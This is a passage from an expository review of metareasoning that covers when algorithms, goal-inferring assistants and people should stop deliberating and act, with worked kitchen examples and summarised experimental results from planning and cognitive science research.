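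These figures assume that checking takes no time, but it often does. Carlin and Zilberstein point out that a program may have to switch away from the calculation to assess its progress, which briefly slows it down. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore subtract a penalty for each check. At each decision, the program now chooses how much longer to run and whether to check again at the end or act. In the kitchen, if each check delays the user by half a second, the plan with checks is worth 51.8, which is still better than 51.25. If a check causes a delay of more than about 0.9 seconds, the assistant should run one calculation and act on the result without checking.

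Quality can also be hard to measure during a run. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. The shortest tour may be 100 miles for one set and 250 for another, so a 260-mile tour could be very poor or nearly perfect. The program cannot be sure which until it knows the best tour, and by then it has no reason to keep searching. An assistant inferring a goal has a similar problem, because it can measure how confident it is but not whether it is right.

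### Predicting progress from the current run

To build a performance profile, a designer often has to run the algorithm to the end on more than a thousand practice problems. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) describes a program that doesn't need one. About every tenth of a second, the program records the quality of its current answer and fits a curve to the record so far to predict later quality. It stops when no later point on the curve would be worth more than the current answer, after subtracting a penalty for delay. A simpler version checks only the next point.

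They compared both versions with Hansen and Zilberstein's methods, which used stored profiles. One test was finding short tours of 50 to 90 cities. The table shows the average utility each method lost compared with stopping at the best moment.

| How far ahead the program looks | Curve from the current run | Stored profile |
|---|---|---|
| To the end | 1.1% to 1.6% | 1.8% to 3.7% |
| One step | 14% to 37% | 34% to 57% |

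Looking further ahead mattered more than where the prediction came from. In simulations of a robot planning a safe path, the new method's average utility on three maps was 87 to 88, compared with 56 to 79 for the stored profile. On a real robot, the program chose a risky path between boxes when the penalty for delay was high, but when the penalty was low, it kept planning until it found a way around them.

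The simple curve beat a method that is provably optimal, but the proof assumes that the stored profile is exact. A profile averages over many problems that may differ from the present one, divides time and quality into coarse steps, and becomes inaccurate if the computer is busier than it was when the profile was built. Svegliato and colleagues' curve adapts to each run, and its largest error on the city tours fell from as much as 21% at the start to under 7% by the end.

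The method relies on early progress to predict later progress. The curves rise and then level off, which suits algorithms whose improvements gradually get smaller. In the original kitchen example, the value of the best action is 49.5 at the start and still 49.5 after 3 seconds, so the record shows no sign of the later jump to 59. An assistant that extended this flat line would stop at 3 seconds, the worst of the four times in the table. A stored profile from earlier mornings would show the jump.

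### When the same quality has different prospects

Hansen and Zilberstein's dynamic program is optimal only if the current quality and time contain everything useful for predicting progress. This is called the Markov assumption. Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, tested what happens when it fails. They compared three stopping rules:

- A curve of average quality over time, from which the program picks a stopping time before it starts.
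- A table of how quality tends to change from each level, used with Hansen and Zilberstein's dynamic program.
- A tree of past runs, which lets the program take account of the whole path by which it reached its present quality.

One task was planning delivery routes, based on real data from a centre with 15 trucks, and the other was scheduling jobs on a machine. Larson and Sandholm built the rules from 1,000 routing problems and 10,000 scheduling problems, then tested them on new problems at many prices for computing time. They scored each rule against the best stopping time in hindsight, with 100% as perfect. The table shows each rule's average score at the price where that average was lowest.

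| Stopping rule | Delivery routes | Job scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | 68% | 95% |
| Table | 13% | 7% |
| Tree | 93% | 99% |

The table did far worse than choosing a stopping time in advance, even though it let the program react to each run. Two runs can be at the same quality while one is still improving and the other has levelled off. The table gives both the same forecast, so the program often kept computing long after it should have stopped.

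Hansen and Zilberstein's method did much worse here than in Svegliato and colleagues' experiment, where the losses were 2% to 4%. The measure of quality may explain much of the difference. Svegliato and colleagues compared each tour with a lower limit on the shortest possible length, which allows for some problems having longer tours than others. Larson and Sandholm used the raw distance or lateness, the kind of measure that Hansen and Zilberstein had warned could predict progress poorly. The tasks and the penalties for delay also differed, so the comparison is not conclusive.

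The kitchen example shows why the value of the best action can be too little information for deciding when to stop. After 3 seconds that value is 49.5, whether the first calculation has raised the probability of tea to 0.75 or changed nothing. In the first case one more calculation may be enough to decide, while in the second the assistant may be making no progress. An assistant that tracks its belief as well as the value can tell these cases apart. Larson and Sandholm added extra information to the tree, such as how evenly the deliveries were spread among the trucks. This raised the score by at most three percentage points, but the tree had little room to improve.

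### Inferring a goal from samples

Goal inference can itself be an anytime algorithm. The assistant samples possible goals, gives each a weight, and adjusts the weights as the user acts. At any moment, the total weight on tea is its estimate of the probability that the user wants tea. More samples make the estimate more accurate but take longer to process.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* introduces a method of this kind called sequential inverse plan search. Each sample contains a goal and part of a plan for reaching it, such as making tea by taking a mug and then opening the caddy. If the user takes a glass instead, the program gives that sample less weight. It extends a plan only when the user reaches the end of it or departs from it, so most steps require little new planning.

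The method also assumes that users plan in the same piecemeal way. A simulated user searches a limited number of possibilities, follows the most promising partial plan and then searches again. The program can therefore recognise the goal of someone who makes a mistake and has to turn back. In a pilot study with eight people, its estimates of what a player wanted had a correlation of 0.89 with human judgements, compared with 0.51 for an older method based on the noisily rational user.

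The older method works out in advance how someone would pursue every goal from any situation. The table compares the two methods on four kinds of puzzle. "Correct" is the share of problems in which the true goal had the highest probability halfway through the user's actions.

| Puzzle (number of goals) | Plan search: correct | Seconds per step | Older method: correct | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
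| Taxi (3) | 56% | 2.6 | 42% | 0.2 |
| Keys and gems (3) | 74% | 0.9 | 33% | 154 |
| Spelling with blocks (5) | 84% | 4.2 | 49% | 64 |
| Attacks on a computer network (20) | 87% | 28 | 5% | 1,069 |

In the gem puzzles, the older method spent 55 minutes preparing and still gave each of the three gems a probability of about one third. In the much smaller taxi puzzle, the older method was faster, and by three quarters of the way through it was also more accurate, at 92% against 67%. An assistant working in a simple setting that rarely changes may do better to prepare for every goal overnight.

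The averages do not show how long plan search takes to produce its first estimate. For the network attacks, it needed 375 seconds for that estimate and 6.6 seconds for each further step. For the gems, it needed 3.3 seconds and then 0.7 seconds per step. These figures are also not a performance profile. They come from ten samples per goal, so they do not show how much accuracy an assistant would lose by stopping at five, and it would need to know that to choose a stopping time.

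### Proposing goals with a neural network

With hundreds of possible goals, ten samples for each may take too long. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to suggest which goals to consider. Its assistant works in simulated homes where the user has one of 661 goals, such as putting two apples and three cupcakes in the fridge. The network proposes 20 goals based on how the home has changed since the start. A planner then predicts the user's next 15 steps for each goal, and the assistant discards a goal if the user does something that isn't in its plan. When no goals are left, or the 15 steps are over, the network proposes 20 more.

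The assistant can act before the samples agree. It uses the share of samples that include a step to estimate how likely the user is to need that step. It multiplies that probability by the time it could save the user, then subtracts its own effort and a penalty for disturbing the home. In one of Puig and colleagues' examples, the assistant knows that the user needs plates but not which table they are for, so it hands the plates to the user.

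Puig and colleagues measured help by how many steps it saved. An assistant that knew the goal achieved a speedup of 1.29, meaning that a user working alone needed about 2.3 times as many steps. NOPA had the highest speedup of the methods that had to infer the goal. Replacing its network with random proposals made the inferences much less accurate, and without its planner they became accurate much later. When ten people took the user's place, NOPA again did better than two simpler assistants.

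Although Puig and colleagues designed NOPA to be fast, they do not report how many seconds it takes to run. Their score counts steps, so an assistant that thought for a minute before each step would score as well as one that responded at once. The results show that good proposals and a check against the user's actions lead to more help, but not that the help would arrive in time in a real home.

### When a stable estimate is wrong

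A small set of samples can mislead the assistant about what the user probably wants. If an exact calculation would give 0.45 for tea, 0.40 for coffee and 0.15 for juice, and the assistant draws 20 goals with those probabilities, coffee will outnumber tea about 36% of the time. Boiling the kettle will still look best more than 99.9% of the time, because steeping tea or grinding coffee looks better only if one hot drink outnumbers the other by at least 15 samples. With only five samples, the assistant will wrongly steep or grind about 8% of the time.

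A more serious problem is that a goal can be missing from the samples. With five samples, there is a 44% chance that none of them is juice. The assistant then gives juice a probability of zero, and reweighting can't raise it. If every sample happens to be tea, the probability of tea is 1 and stays there whatever the user does. A program that stops when its estimate has been steady for a few seconds would stop here, even though the estimate is steady only because the samples contain no other goal.

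Many sampling methods periodically replace low-weight samples with copies of high-weight ones. This concentrates computing on likely goals, but it can also remove goals by chance. If a program has ten equally weighted samples, five for tea, four for coffee and one for juice, and draws ten new samples from them with replacement, juice disappears 35% of the time. Repeated rounds make the samples more alike even when the assistant learns nothing new about the user. After 20 rounds, the chance that two samples picked at random (possibly the same one twice) are for different goals falls from 58% to about 7% on average.

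Sequential inverse plan search reduces this risk by resampling only when a few samples hold most of the weight. It can also bring back discarded goals that the user now seems close to reaching, though the results in the table did not use this feature. NOPA starts again when the user's actions fit none of its samples. But if its network gives the true goal a 1% chance on each draw, a batch of 20 will include it only 18% of the time.

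More samples help with this kind of false convergence because the user's goal is on the assistant's list and the program has merely failed to draw it. They would not have helped in the earlier cocoa example, where the goal was not on the list. An assistant can test for this kind of false convergence by drawing a second, independent set of samples and comparing the two estimates. If they disagree, it needs more samples. Agreement is better evidence of convergence than one steady estimate, unless a network proposed both sets and rarely suggests the user's goal.

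## How do people act on unfinished reasoning?

People also have to act before they have finished reasoning. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured when people stop reasoning, mostly in decisions that take a second or two, and compared the results with the best possible stopping rule. Their starting point is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Inspectors originally used it in quality control to stop testing a batch as soon as the evidence was clear enough.

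### Adding up evidence until it reaches a bound

Wald's test decides between two hypotheses, such as tea and coffee. The decision-maker keeps a running total in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds on one hypothesis against the other, and each observation adds to it:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[P(observation | tea) / P(observation | coffee)]

The decision-maker answers "tea" if the total reaches an upper bound and "coffee" if it reaches a lower bound. Between the bounds, they observe again.

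Suppose a human helper takes over from the assistant in the kitchen and has to choose between making tea and coffee, which the user is equally likely to want. The helper watches which tin the user glances at. Each glance falls on the tin the user wants with probability 0.7, so a glance at the tea adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the log odds of tea, and a glance at the coffee subtracts 0.85. Opposite glances cancel out, so the bound amounts to a required lead, which is the number of extra glances one tin must get over the other.

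The right drink saves the user 80 seconds and the wrong one wastes 60. The table shows the average net saving for each lead, depending on how many seconds of delay each glance adds.

| Lead required | Chance of the right drink | Average number of glances | Net saving, 2 s per glance | 5 s per glance | 10 s per glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 36.0 | 33.0 | 28.0 |
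| 2 | 84% | 3.4 | 51.4 | 41.0 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 93% | 6.4 | 57.0 | 37.8 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 97% | 9.3 | 56.7 | 28.7 | −18.0 |

The best lead is three when glances come quickly, two when each takes 5 seconds and one when each takes 10. It rises when mistakes waste more time. If the wrong drink wasted 140 seconds instead of 60, the best lead at 5 seconds per glance would rise from two to three.

In many experiments the evidence arrives as a continuous stream, and Wald's test then becomes the drift-diffusion model. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* gives its equation:

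dX = μ dt + σ dW

X is the evidence so far, μ is the average rate at which it builds up (the drift), and σ dW is random noise. The person chooses when X reaches a bound. Stronger evidence makes the drift steeper, so decisions are faster and more accurate. Lowering the bounds makes all decisions faster but less accurate. The model can account for people's choices and reaction times together, once a fraction of a second is added for seeing and moving.

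### Why the bound should fall

*The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making* (Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues, 2012) lists two of the conditions under which a fixed bound is best: the cost of each further observation must stay the same, and the decision-maker must know how difficult the decision is.

The best bound falls as a deadline approaches because the remaining evidence has less chance of changing the choice. With glances every 2 seconds and no deadline, the helper should wait for a lead of three. But if there is time for only two more glances, they can at most cancel a lead of two, so the helper should act on that lead at once. With one glance left, a lead of one is enough. People often don't know exactly when their time will run out. *Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines* (Frazier and Yu, 2007) shows that the best bound also falls steadily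 for a large class of uncertain deadlines.

Unknown difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose half of all users look at the tin they want 90% of the time, and the other half look around at random. If the first two glances both go to the tea, the probability of tea is 80%. If six of the first ten go to the tea and four to the coffee, the lead is again two, but the probability of tea is only 51%. By then there is a 97% chance that this user is looking around at random, so more watching will hardly help. The helper should pick a drink, even though its belief is much weaker than the one that would have justified stopping after two glances.

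### Do people adjust when time becomes more costly?

In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) made taking longer to decide a greater disadvantage, without telling their four participants. The participants watched a patch of moving dots, some of which drifted left or right while the rest jumped about, and answered by looking at a target on one side. They gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for each wrong answer, and were told to earn as many points per minute as possible.

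After ten sessions at a stable level, the researchers secretly put deadlines on a random half of the trials for twenty sessions. If a person did not answer in time, the trial ended without a score, much as it did when they blinked. The deadlines would have cancelled about 10% of trials if nobody had changed their behaviour.

People sped up, and the deadlines cancelled fewer than 5% of trials. On trials without a deadline, reaction times fell by 34% on average when the dots had no overall direction, and by 9% when the motion was strongest. So people mainly saved time on decisions where more watching would have gained them little. Accuracy fell slightly, but the drop was statistically reliable only when the researchers pooled the data from all four people. Three of the four became much faster within the first session, after no more than 12 cancelled trials. When the researchers removed the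 deadlines, three people slowed down again but remained faster than they had been originally.

The results also suggest that people's bounds fall during a decision. Among trials of equal difficulty, slower answers were less accurate. With a fixed bound, accuracy would not depend on how long the answer took. Kira and colleagues worked out each person's bounds from the reaction times and found that the bounds fell over time. They started lower or fell faster when people had more to lose by taking longer.

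Each person earned points at an impressive 99% or so of the best possible rate. A range of bounds can do almost equally well, though, so this is weaker evidence of fine adjustment than it seems. In the table for the kitchen example, with glances every 2 seconds, a lead of four is worth only 0.5% less than the best lead. In the dots experiment, the four people's bounds had quite different shapes, and one person would have lost nothing by keeping the old bounds after the change. All four had also practised at length with their points per minute on the screen, a display that someone deciding how long to think about an unfamiliar problem doesn't have.

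### Deciding on a single mental sample

When people think instead of watching dots, the evidence has to come from their own minds. One theory is that they imagine possibilities, with likelier ones coming to mind more often, and choose the answer that most of them support. This is similar to the sampling programs in the previous section, but people seem to draw very few samples. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) ask in *One and Done* whether drawing so few could be sensible.

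Suppose one of two answers is right with probability p, which is at least 0.5. Someone who could calculate p exactly would always choose that answer and be right with probability p. Someone who draws k samples chooses it with probability q, the chance that most of the samples favour it, and is right with probability:

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

With one sample, q equals p. If p is 0.7, a single sample gives the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 70% for the exact calculation. Vul and colleagues average over all values of p, treating them as equally likely. In the table, each right answer earns a point, each wrong one loses a point, and carrying out a decision takes 3 seconds in addition to the thinking time.

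| Samples per decision | Right answers | Points per minute, 0.5 s per sample | Points per minute, 0.2 s per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 70% | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 71% | 4.7 | 6.4 |

Even with unlimited samples, only 75% of answers would be right, so the first sample provides most of the possible gain. Vul and colleagues find that it is best to take one sample and move on to the next decision when an action takes less than about ten times as long as a sample. They think a ratio near ten is reasonable for laboratory tasks, though they call this speculation. Using a stopping rule like Wald's instead of a fixed number of samples barely changes the average number drawn. With up to 32 possible answers, one sample is still best over a wide range of action and sample times, but the best number can reach 75 if samples are quick enough.

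Some evidence suggests that people act on unfinished reasoning. In one experiment that Vul and colleagues describe, more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then sorted seven test objects. The group's average matched an exact calculation over every possible sorting rule, but individuals behaved as if they had picked one or a few rules and used them throughout. Mozer and colleagues object that anyone who bases a decision on two samples is not approximating the exact calculation in any useful sense. Another possible explanation is that people know little, and guess baking times, for example, from the few cakes they remember. Vul and colleagues accept that it is sometimes impossible to tell whether people are using few samples or have little knowledge.

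Vul and colleagues also compared 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly bet on one of two outcomes. The more money people could gain by choosing carefully, the more samples they seemed to use, with a correlation of 0.61. However, the studies differed in many other ways, and the number of samples was estimated from how often people chose the more likely outcome.

The argument assumes that another decision is always waiting, so that time saved on one earns points on the next, and that every answer is either right or wrong. These conditions often don't hold for an assistant. With the original payoffs in the kitchen, an assistant that draws one drink from its belief and acts on it will steep tea 45% of the time, grind coffee 40% of the time and otherwise wait. On average this wastes a quarter of a second, while boiling the kettle saves 49.5 seconds. The assistant never boils the kettle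 because that is not the best action for any single drink. It has to consider at least two drinks together to see the advantage.

People who consider only a few outcomes can also miss rare disasters. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where a person who imagines one outcome will overlook the bullet five times out of six. They suggest that people might sample extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. Psychologists usually call it a bias when dramatic events come to mind too easily, but *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* similarly proposes that this might be a rational use of limited time if it directs attention to the outcomes that matter most.

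### Biases as a sign of sensible stopping

Resource rationality is the idea that people make good use of the limited time and computation they have. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) illustrates it with the Rubik's cube. A computer can solve any cube in at most 20 moves by using a huge table of solutions. The fastest people need around 50 moves, but their method fits in a short booklet, which makes it the better solution for a human brain.

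The same idea may explain anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they started from. Vul and colleagues' calculation assumes that each sample is independent, but programs often draw samples by starting somewhere and adjusting step by step. The early samples are then biased towards the starting point. As Vul and colleagues note, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman argued in 2012 that when every step takes time or effort, the best choice is to stop after very few steps and accept the bias.

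Suppose someone estimates how long a cake will take to bake. They start from 20 minutes, although everything they know points to 30, and each step of thought closes 30% of the remaining gap. The first step reduces the error by 3 minutes, the next by 2.1, then 1.5, 1.03 and 0.7. If a step is worth taking only when it removes at least a minute of error, they should stop after four steps, at 27.6 minutes. If they have less time and each step must remove at least 2 minutes, they should stop after two, at 25.1. The account therefore predicts more anchoring when time is short and less when mistakes are serious. If people's estimates were equally biased whatever the time pressure, the account would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

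People also start acting before they finish planning. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, had people solve 23 puzzles from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes to marked squares. Nine were impossible, and participants could press a button to say so. A few people saw this before moving, but most found out only after they had started, about 15 moves in on average. A program designed to plan like a person took about 36 moves. Zhang and colleagues think that online participants may have run out of patience. The result shows that people act on partial plans. To show that they stop planning at the best moment, we would also need to know what further planning would have gained them.

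If people do choose well when to stop thinking, they must do it without spending longer on that choice than on the problem. Callaway and colleagues took the idea for their learned policy from research suggesting that people learn from experience which kinds of thinking are useful. They point to Garry Kasparov's chess match against the computer Deep Blue. Kasparov lost by 3.5 to 2.5, although he evaluated about three positions a second and the computer evaluated 200 million, so he must have been very selective about which ones to consider.

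### Can any behaviour be made to look rational?

Critics object that a theory like this can explain almost anything if researchers are free to choose the penalties it assumes. In the kitchen, a helper who acts on a lead of one is acting optimally if each glance carries a penalty of about 8 to 28 seconds. Waiting for a lead of two is optimal if the penalty is 4 to 8 seconds, and waiting for a lead of three is optimal if it is 2 to 4. A researcher who sees only the helper's choices can therefore always find a penalty that makes them rational.

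Drugowitsch and colleagues took the decisions of two monkeys and six people in a moving-dots task and calculated what penalty for time would make those decisions the best possible. The penalty stayed nearly constant at first and then rose quickly. *Increased decision thresholds enhance information gathering performance in juvenile Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)* similarly explains a falling decision threshold in a card-drawing task partly by a penalty that seems to grow with each card. Both explanations may be right, but a person who misjudges time or gets bored might make the same choices as someone who faces a rising penalty and stops at exactly the right moment.

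The best defence is to test the theory on something other than the behaviour used to set the cost. Drugowitsch and colleagues predicted that signals of growing urgency in the brain would be the same on easy and hard trials, because the decision-maker does not know in advance whether a trial is easy or hard. Recordings of brain activity matched the prediction. This supports the general form of the theory more than the particular cost they estimated, since many other costs would lead to the same prediction.

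Kira and colleagues' experiment answers the objection more directly. They calculated the best bounds from the points and times in the task, with no adjustable term for effort. They then changed the penalty for taking time, and the bounds moved as the theory predicted. The defence is therefore strong for brief, well-practised judgements, but for anchoring and planning it is only as strong as the experiments that fix the weight of time and effort in advance.

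### What a pause reveals about someone's goal

A person's pauses can also show others what they want. If someone stands a long time in front of a locked door, an observer may guess that they want to get in. Zhang and colleagues tested how much such pauses matter. After solving the Sokoban puzzles, their participants watched another player make a few moves and judged which of two squares the player was aiming for. The researchers varied the player's moves and how long the player thought before the first real choice. They analysed the answers of 95 people.

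In some puzzles, one goal was easy and the other was hard or impossible. Before seeing any moves, participants gave the easy goal an average probability of 0.69. After a move that suited both goals, this rose to 0.86 if the pause before the move was short, but only to 0.75 if it was long. The odds of the easy goal were therefore about twice as high after a short pause as after a long one. Moves that pointed to one goal or the other had a much larger effect. They shifted the probability of a goal from 0.56 to either 0.81 or 0.24, about a 13-fold difference in odds between the two outcomes.

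The researchers also expected a long pause to suggest a goal with two good routes, because the player would have to choose between them. But the length of the pause barely changed people's judgements. On average, they gave the goal with a single route a probability of 0.58 after a short pause and 0.56 after a long one. That may have been reasonable, because when participants solved these puzzles themselves, they planned for only slightly longer when the goal had two routes (6.8 seconds, compared with 5.9 for one route). The difference between hard and easy goals was much larger (7.8 seconds compared with 2.8). Overall, a model that left out pauses predicted people's judgements slightly better than one that included them, although including pauses improved predictions for the easy and hard goals.

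An assistant could use pauses in the same way. Suppose the user hesitates before taking the mug, and hesitation is twice as likely if they want tea as if they want coffee or juice, because there are several teas to choose from. The assistant's probabilities for tea, coffee and juice change from 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 to 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10. Boiling the kettle is still the best action, worth 53 seconds compared with 27 for steeping tea. A pause would matter more if the assistant were already close to changing its action.

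A user's actions are also harder to interpret while the user is still thinking. In the dots experiment, slow answers were more often wrong than fast ones of equal difficulty. If the same holds in a kitchen, a tin that the user picks up after a long hesitation is weaker evidence of what they want than one they pick up at once. The user may have started without a complete plan. Zhang and colleagues found that a model of a player who plans while moving matched observers' judgements much better than a model of one who plans everything first. An assistant should therefore allow for false starts, as sequential inverse plan search does.

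People also change their minds after they have begun to move. In *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* (Burk, Ingram and colleagues, 2014), people reached for one of two targets and switched less often when the targets were further apart. The best explanation was that people needed more evidence to switch when switching took more effort. Early help could have the same effect. If the assistant starts steeping tea as soon as the user touches the caddy, switching to coffee becomes more trouble, and a user who was still undecided may settle for tea. The assistant would then count its guess as correct, even though it had helped create the preference.

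## When should a first action be taken before the plan is finished?

Waiting usually wastes the user's time, but it can also rule out an option. Suppose the user in the kitchen has to leave in four minutes, the kettle takes two minutes to boil, and tea needs a minute and a half to steep. If the kettle isn't on within 30 seconds, there won't be time for tea, so the assistant may need to switch it on before it has worked out the rest of the plan.

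### Moving before the route is complete

Early search programs had to find a complete solution before making their first move, so they could not be used in real time, as Korf (1987) pointed out in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*. His method, real-time A*, looks a limited number of moves ahead, estimates how far each resulting position is from the goal, makes one move towards the most promising position and searches again. It makes only one move at a time because the estimates are rough, and the next search may favour a different second move.

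Korf's 1988 paper with the same title reports results on sliding-tile puzzles. With 15 tiles, a program that looked 22 moves ahead needed 106 moves on average, twice the minimum. With 24 tiles, a puzzle that no such search had solved before, it needed about four times the estimated minimum. Korf also proves that the method eventually reaches the goal in a finite puzzle where every move has a positive cost and the goal can be reached from every position. Under those conditions, a bad move only makes the solution longer, but the guarantee fails if a move can lead to a dead end.

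A program that commits to several moves at once takes a bigger risk, but it can plan what comes next while it carries them out. *When to Commit to an Action in Online Planning and Search* (Gu, Ruml and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that weighs this risk against the extra planning time. Committing to the leading option now lets the program spend all its search time on what follows, while waiting uses part of that time to check whether another option is better. The paper's formula for this choice is rough and undervalues waiting, because it gives the other option its ordinary expected cost even when the program has switched to it after finding that it looks better.

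Gu and colleagues tested their method on grid maps with "tar pits", squares that are easy to enter and very slow to leave. Programs that always committed to their whole route tended to enter small pits near the start. A program that committed to one move at a time handled the small pits well, but when its search was slow it failed to detect a large trap near the goal. Gu and colleagues' program committed to only a few moves at a time among the small pits, then to long stretches of open ground, which gave it time to search far enough ahead to avoid the trap. They designed the maps to pose these difficulties, so the results do not show how often the method would help elsewhere.

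Recent work on robots uses the same trade-off. In *Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026), a robot that commits to a longer movement gives its planner more time, which allows a better plan. The agents in *PACE* (2026) reason about their next action while the current one is under way.

### Plans that expire during planning

None of these methods deals with an outside deadline, such as the user leaving the house. A designer could allow a fixed time for planning, but if the allowance is too long the planner may find no feasible plan, and if it is too short the plan may be late. Cashmore, Coles and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Planning while the Clock Ticks*, describe a planner that takes account of the time its own search is using. For each partial plan, it works out the latest moment at which the plan could start, and drops the plan once that moment has passed. It also estimates how much longer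 the search will take:

remaining search time = (expansion delay × steps left) / partial plans examined per second

The expansion delay is the average number of partial plans that the search examines between creating one and returning to it. Suppose the delay is 50, the tea plan needs six more steps, and the assistant examines 100 partial plans a second. Finishing the tea plan will take about three seconds. If tea has to start within two seconds, the assistant should work on something else.

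*Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple case in which dropping expired plans is not enough. Two partial plans each need five more minutes of computing, and both expire in six minutes. A planner that divides its time equally finishes neither, so it should choose one and ignore the other. In general, finding the division of time most likely to produce a usable plan is NP-hard.

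These planners still have to complete a plan before acting. If an assistant has to start making tea within 30 seconds but needs 40 seconds to plan, it cannot make the tea.

### Starting one plan while others are unfinished

Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, remove that restriction. In their model, several searches are looking for a plan, and each has:

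- a known list of first actions, H;
- a probability M(t) that the search will finish after at most t units of computing;
- a latest time D by which the rest of the plan, still unknown, must start in order to meet the deadline.

At each moment, the program can give the next unit of computing to one search or start the next action on one of the lists. Computing continues while the action runs, but starting an action ends every search whose list does not begin with the actions taken so far, including the new one. If the assistant puts tea leaves in the only pot, it ends the search for a way to make coffee in that pot. If it fills the kettle, which is the first action on both lists, both searches continue. The aim is to maximise the probability that at least one search finishes and the program completes its plan in time.

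Elboher and colleagues describe a traveller who has to reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes. The train leaves in 6 minutes and takes 22, but there is a 20% chance that the traveller will then need a 10-minute bus ride. A taxi takes 22 minutes, including the phone call, and payment takes another 1 or 10 minutes, with equal chances. The program planning the trip takes 8 minutes to complete the train plan and either 4 or 8 minutes, with equal chances, to complete the taxi plan.

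If the program has to complete a plan first, the train will leave before the train plan is ready. The taxi gets there in time only if its plan takes 4 minutes to complete and payment takes 1 minute. The probability of both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A program that can act earlier should work on the taxi plan for 4 minutes. If that produces a plan with quick payment, the traveller calls a taxi. Otherwise the traveller catches the train, and the program works out the rest on the way. The probability of success is now 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. If the traveller had only 25 minutes, no completed plan would be in time, but calling a taxi immediately would still succeed with probability 0.5.

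Elboher and colleagues prove that when the program knows each D in advance, at least one of the best policies is "lazy", meaning that it delays every action as long as the deadline allows. The result depends on the model's assumption that finishing early has no benefit, while starting early may end a search that would have succeeded. An assistant whose user benefits from every second saved has a reason to start sooner, especially with actions that rule nothing out.

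Finding the best policy is again NP-hard. Using standard methods, the researchers could compute it only for one or two searches, so they tested shortcuts on problems derived from the 15-tile puzzle, with simulated outcomes. One simple shortcut chooses what to compute as if no action could start early, and starts an action only when the chosen search would otherwise be too late. When moves were quick, most methods usually succeeded. As moves took longer and time became tighter, methods that had to finish planning first got worse, while those that could start early did better. The simple shortcut succeeded slightly less often than the best methods but ran orders of magnitude faster.

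### Counting what more search would reveal

The model treats M and D as fixed estimates until a search finishes. In a real planner, those estimates can be badly wrong at first and improve during the search. Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* that a bad estimate wastes only a little search when the program is choosing what to compute, but can make the goal unreachable when the program starts an action it cannot take back.

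They correct this by counting what another computation would reveal before the program has to choose. Suppose the user would accept either tea or coffee, has to leave soon and owns only one pot. The assistant has a 60% chance of finishing in time if it starts either drink now, and a 40% chance if it completes a whole plan first. On these figures it should start the tea. But suppose a little more search would show whether tea can be ready in time. In the 60% of cases where it can, the assistant starts the tea and succeeds. In the other 40% it starts the coffee, which now has a 50% chance because of the delay. The probability of success after searching is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is 0.2 higher than if the assistant starts the tea now.

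That difference is the net value of information from the search. If the search took much longer, the assistant might have only a 70% chance of making tea in time after finding that tea was feasible, and only a 20% chance of making coffee. Searching first would then succeed with probability 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50, so the assistant should start the tea at once.

The full version of this calculation is a POMDP that no planner could solve in real time. Even a version that looks only one computation ahead is too slow, so Coles and colleagues use an approximate rule:

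1. Estimate the probability of success if the program starts nothing yet.
2. For each action that could start now, estimate the probability of success using only the plans that begin with it. These plans have more time, because their first action is already under way.
3. Start the most promising action if it beats waiting by more than a set threshold, and if the search has already explored the plans that begin with it.
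4. If an action looks promising but the search has barely explored it, search only the plans that begin with it for now, without starting the action.

In the experiments, step 3 required the search to have examined at least 10 partial plans beginning with the action and to have at least 10 more waiting. The threshold was 0.025, 0.1 or 0.25. The main test came from a robot competition in which one to three robots carry parts between machines to fill orders before a deadline. The researchers simulated faster and slower computers by changing how many partial plans the planner could examine per second. They compared the rule with a version of the same planner that waits for a complete plan, which Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2021) had developed in *Situated Temporal Planning Using Deadline-aware Metareasoning*.

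On slow computers, the planner that could act before finishing its plan solved many more problems. This advantage shrank as the computers got faster, and Coles and colleagues expect waiting to be better on fast enough computers, because an early action can be wrong. On an office delivery task, nearly every version of the planner solved nearly every problem, so starting early could help little.

When the researchers relaxed the requirement to explore first by reducing the two minimums from 10 to 1, the planner acted on weak evidence and, on faster computers, did worse than waiting. When they removed step 4, waiting was better on faster computers in the two-robot version. Acting early therefore helped most when time was short, and the program still needed to check an action before taking it.

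The tests used simulations in which actions never failed and the goal was known. An assistant that does not know the user's goal has another reason to wait, because the user's next move may reveal it. The assistant can make the same comparison, counting what it would learn from the user as well as from its own search.

### Keeping options open

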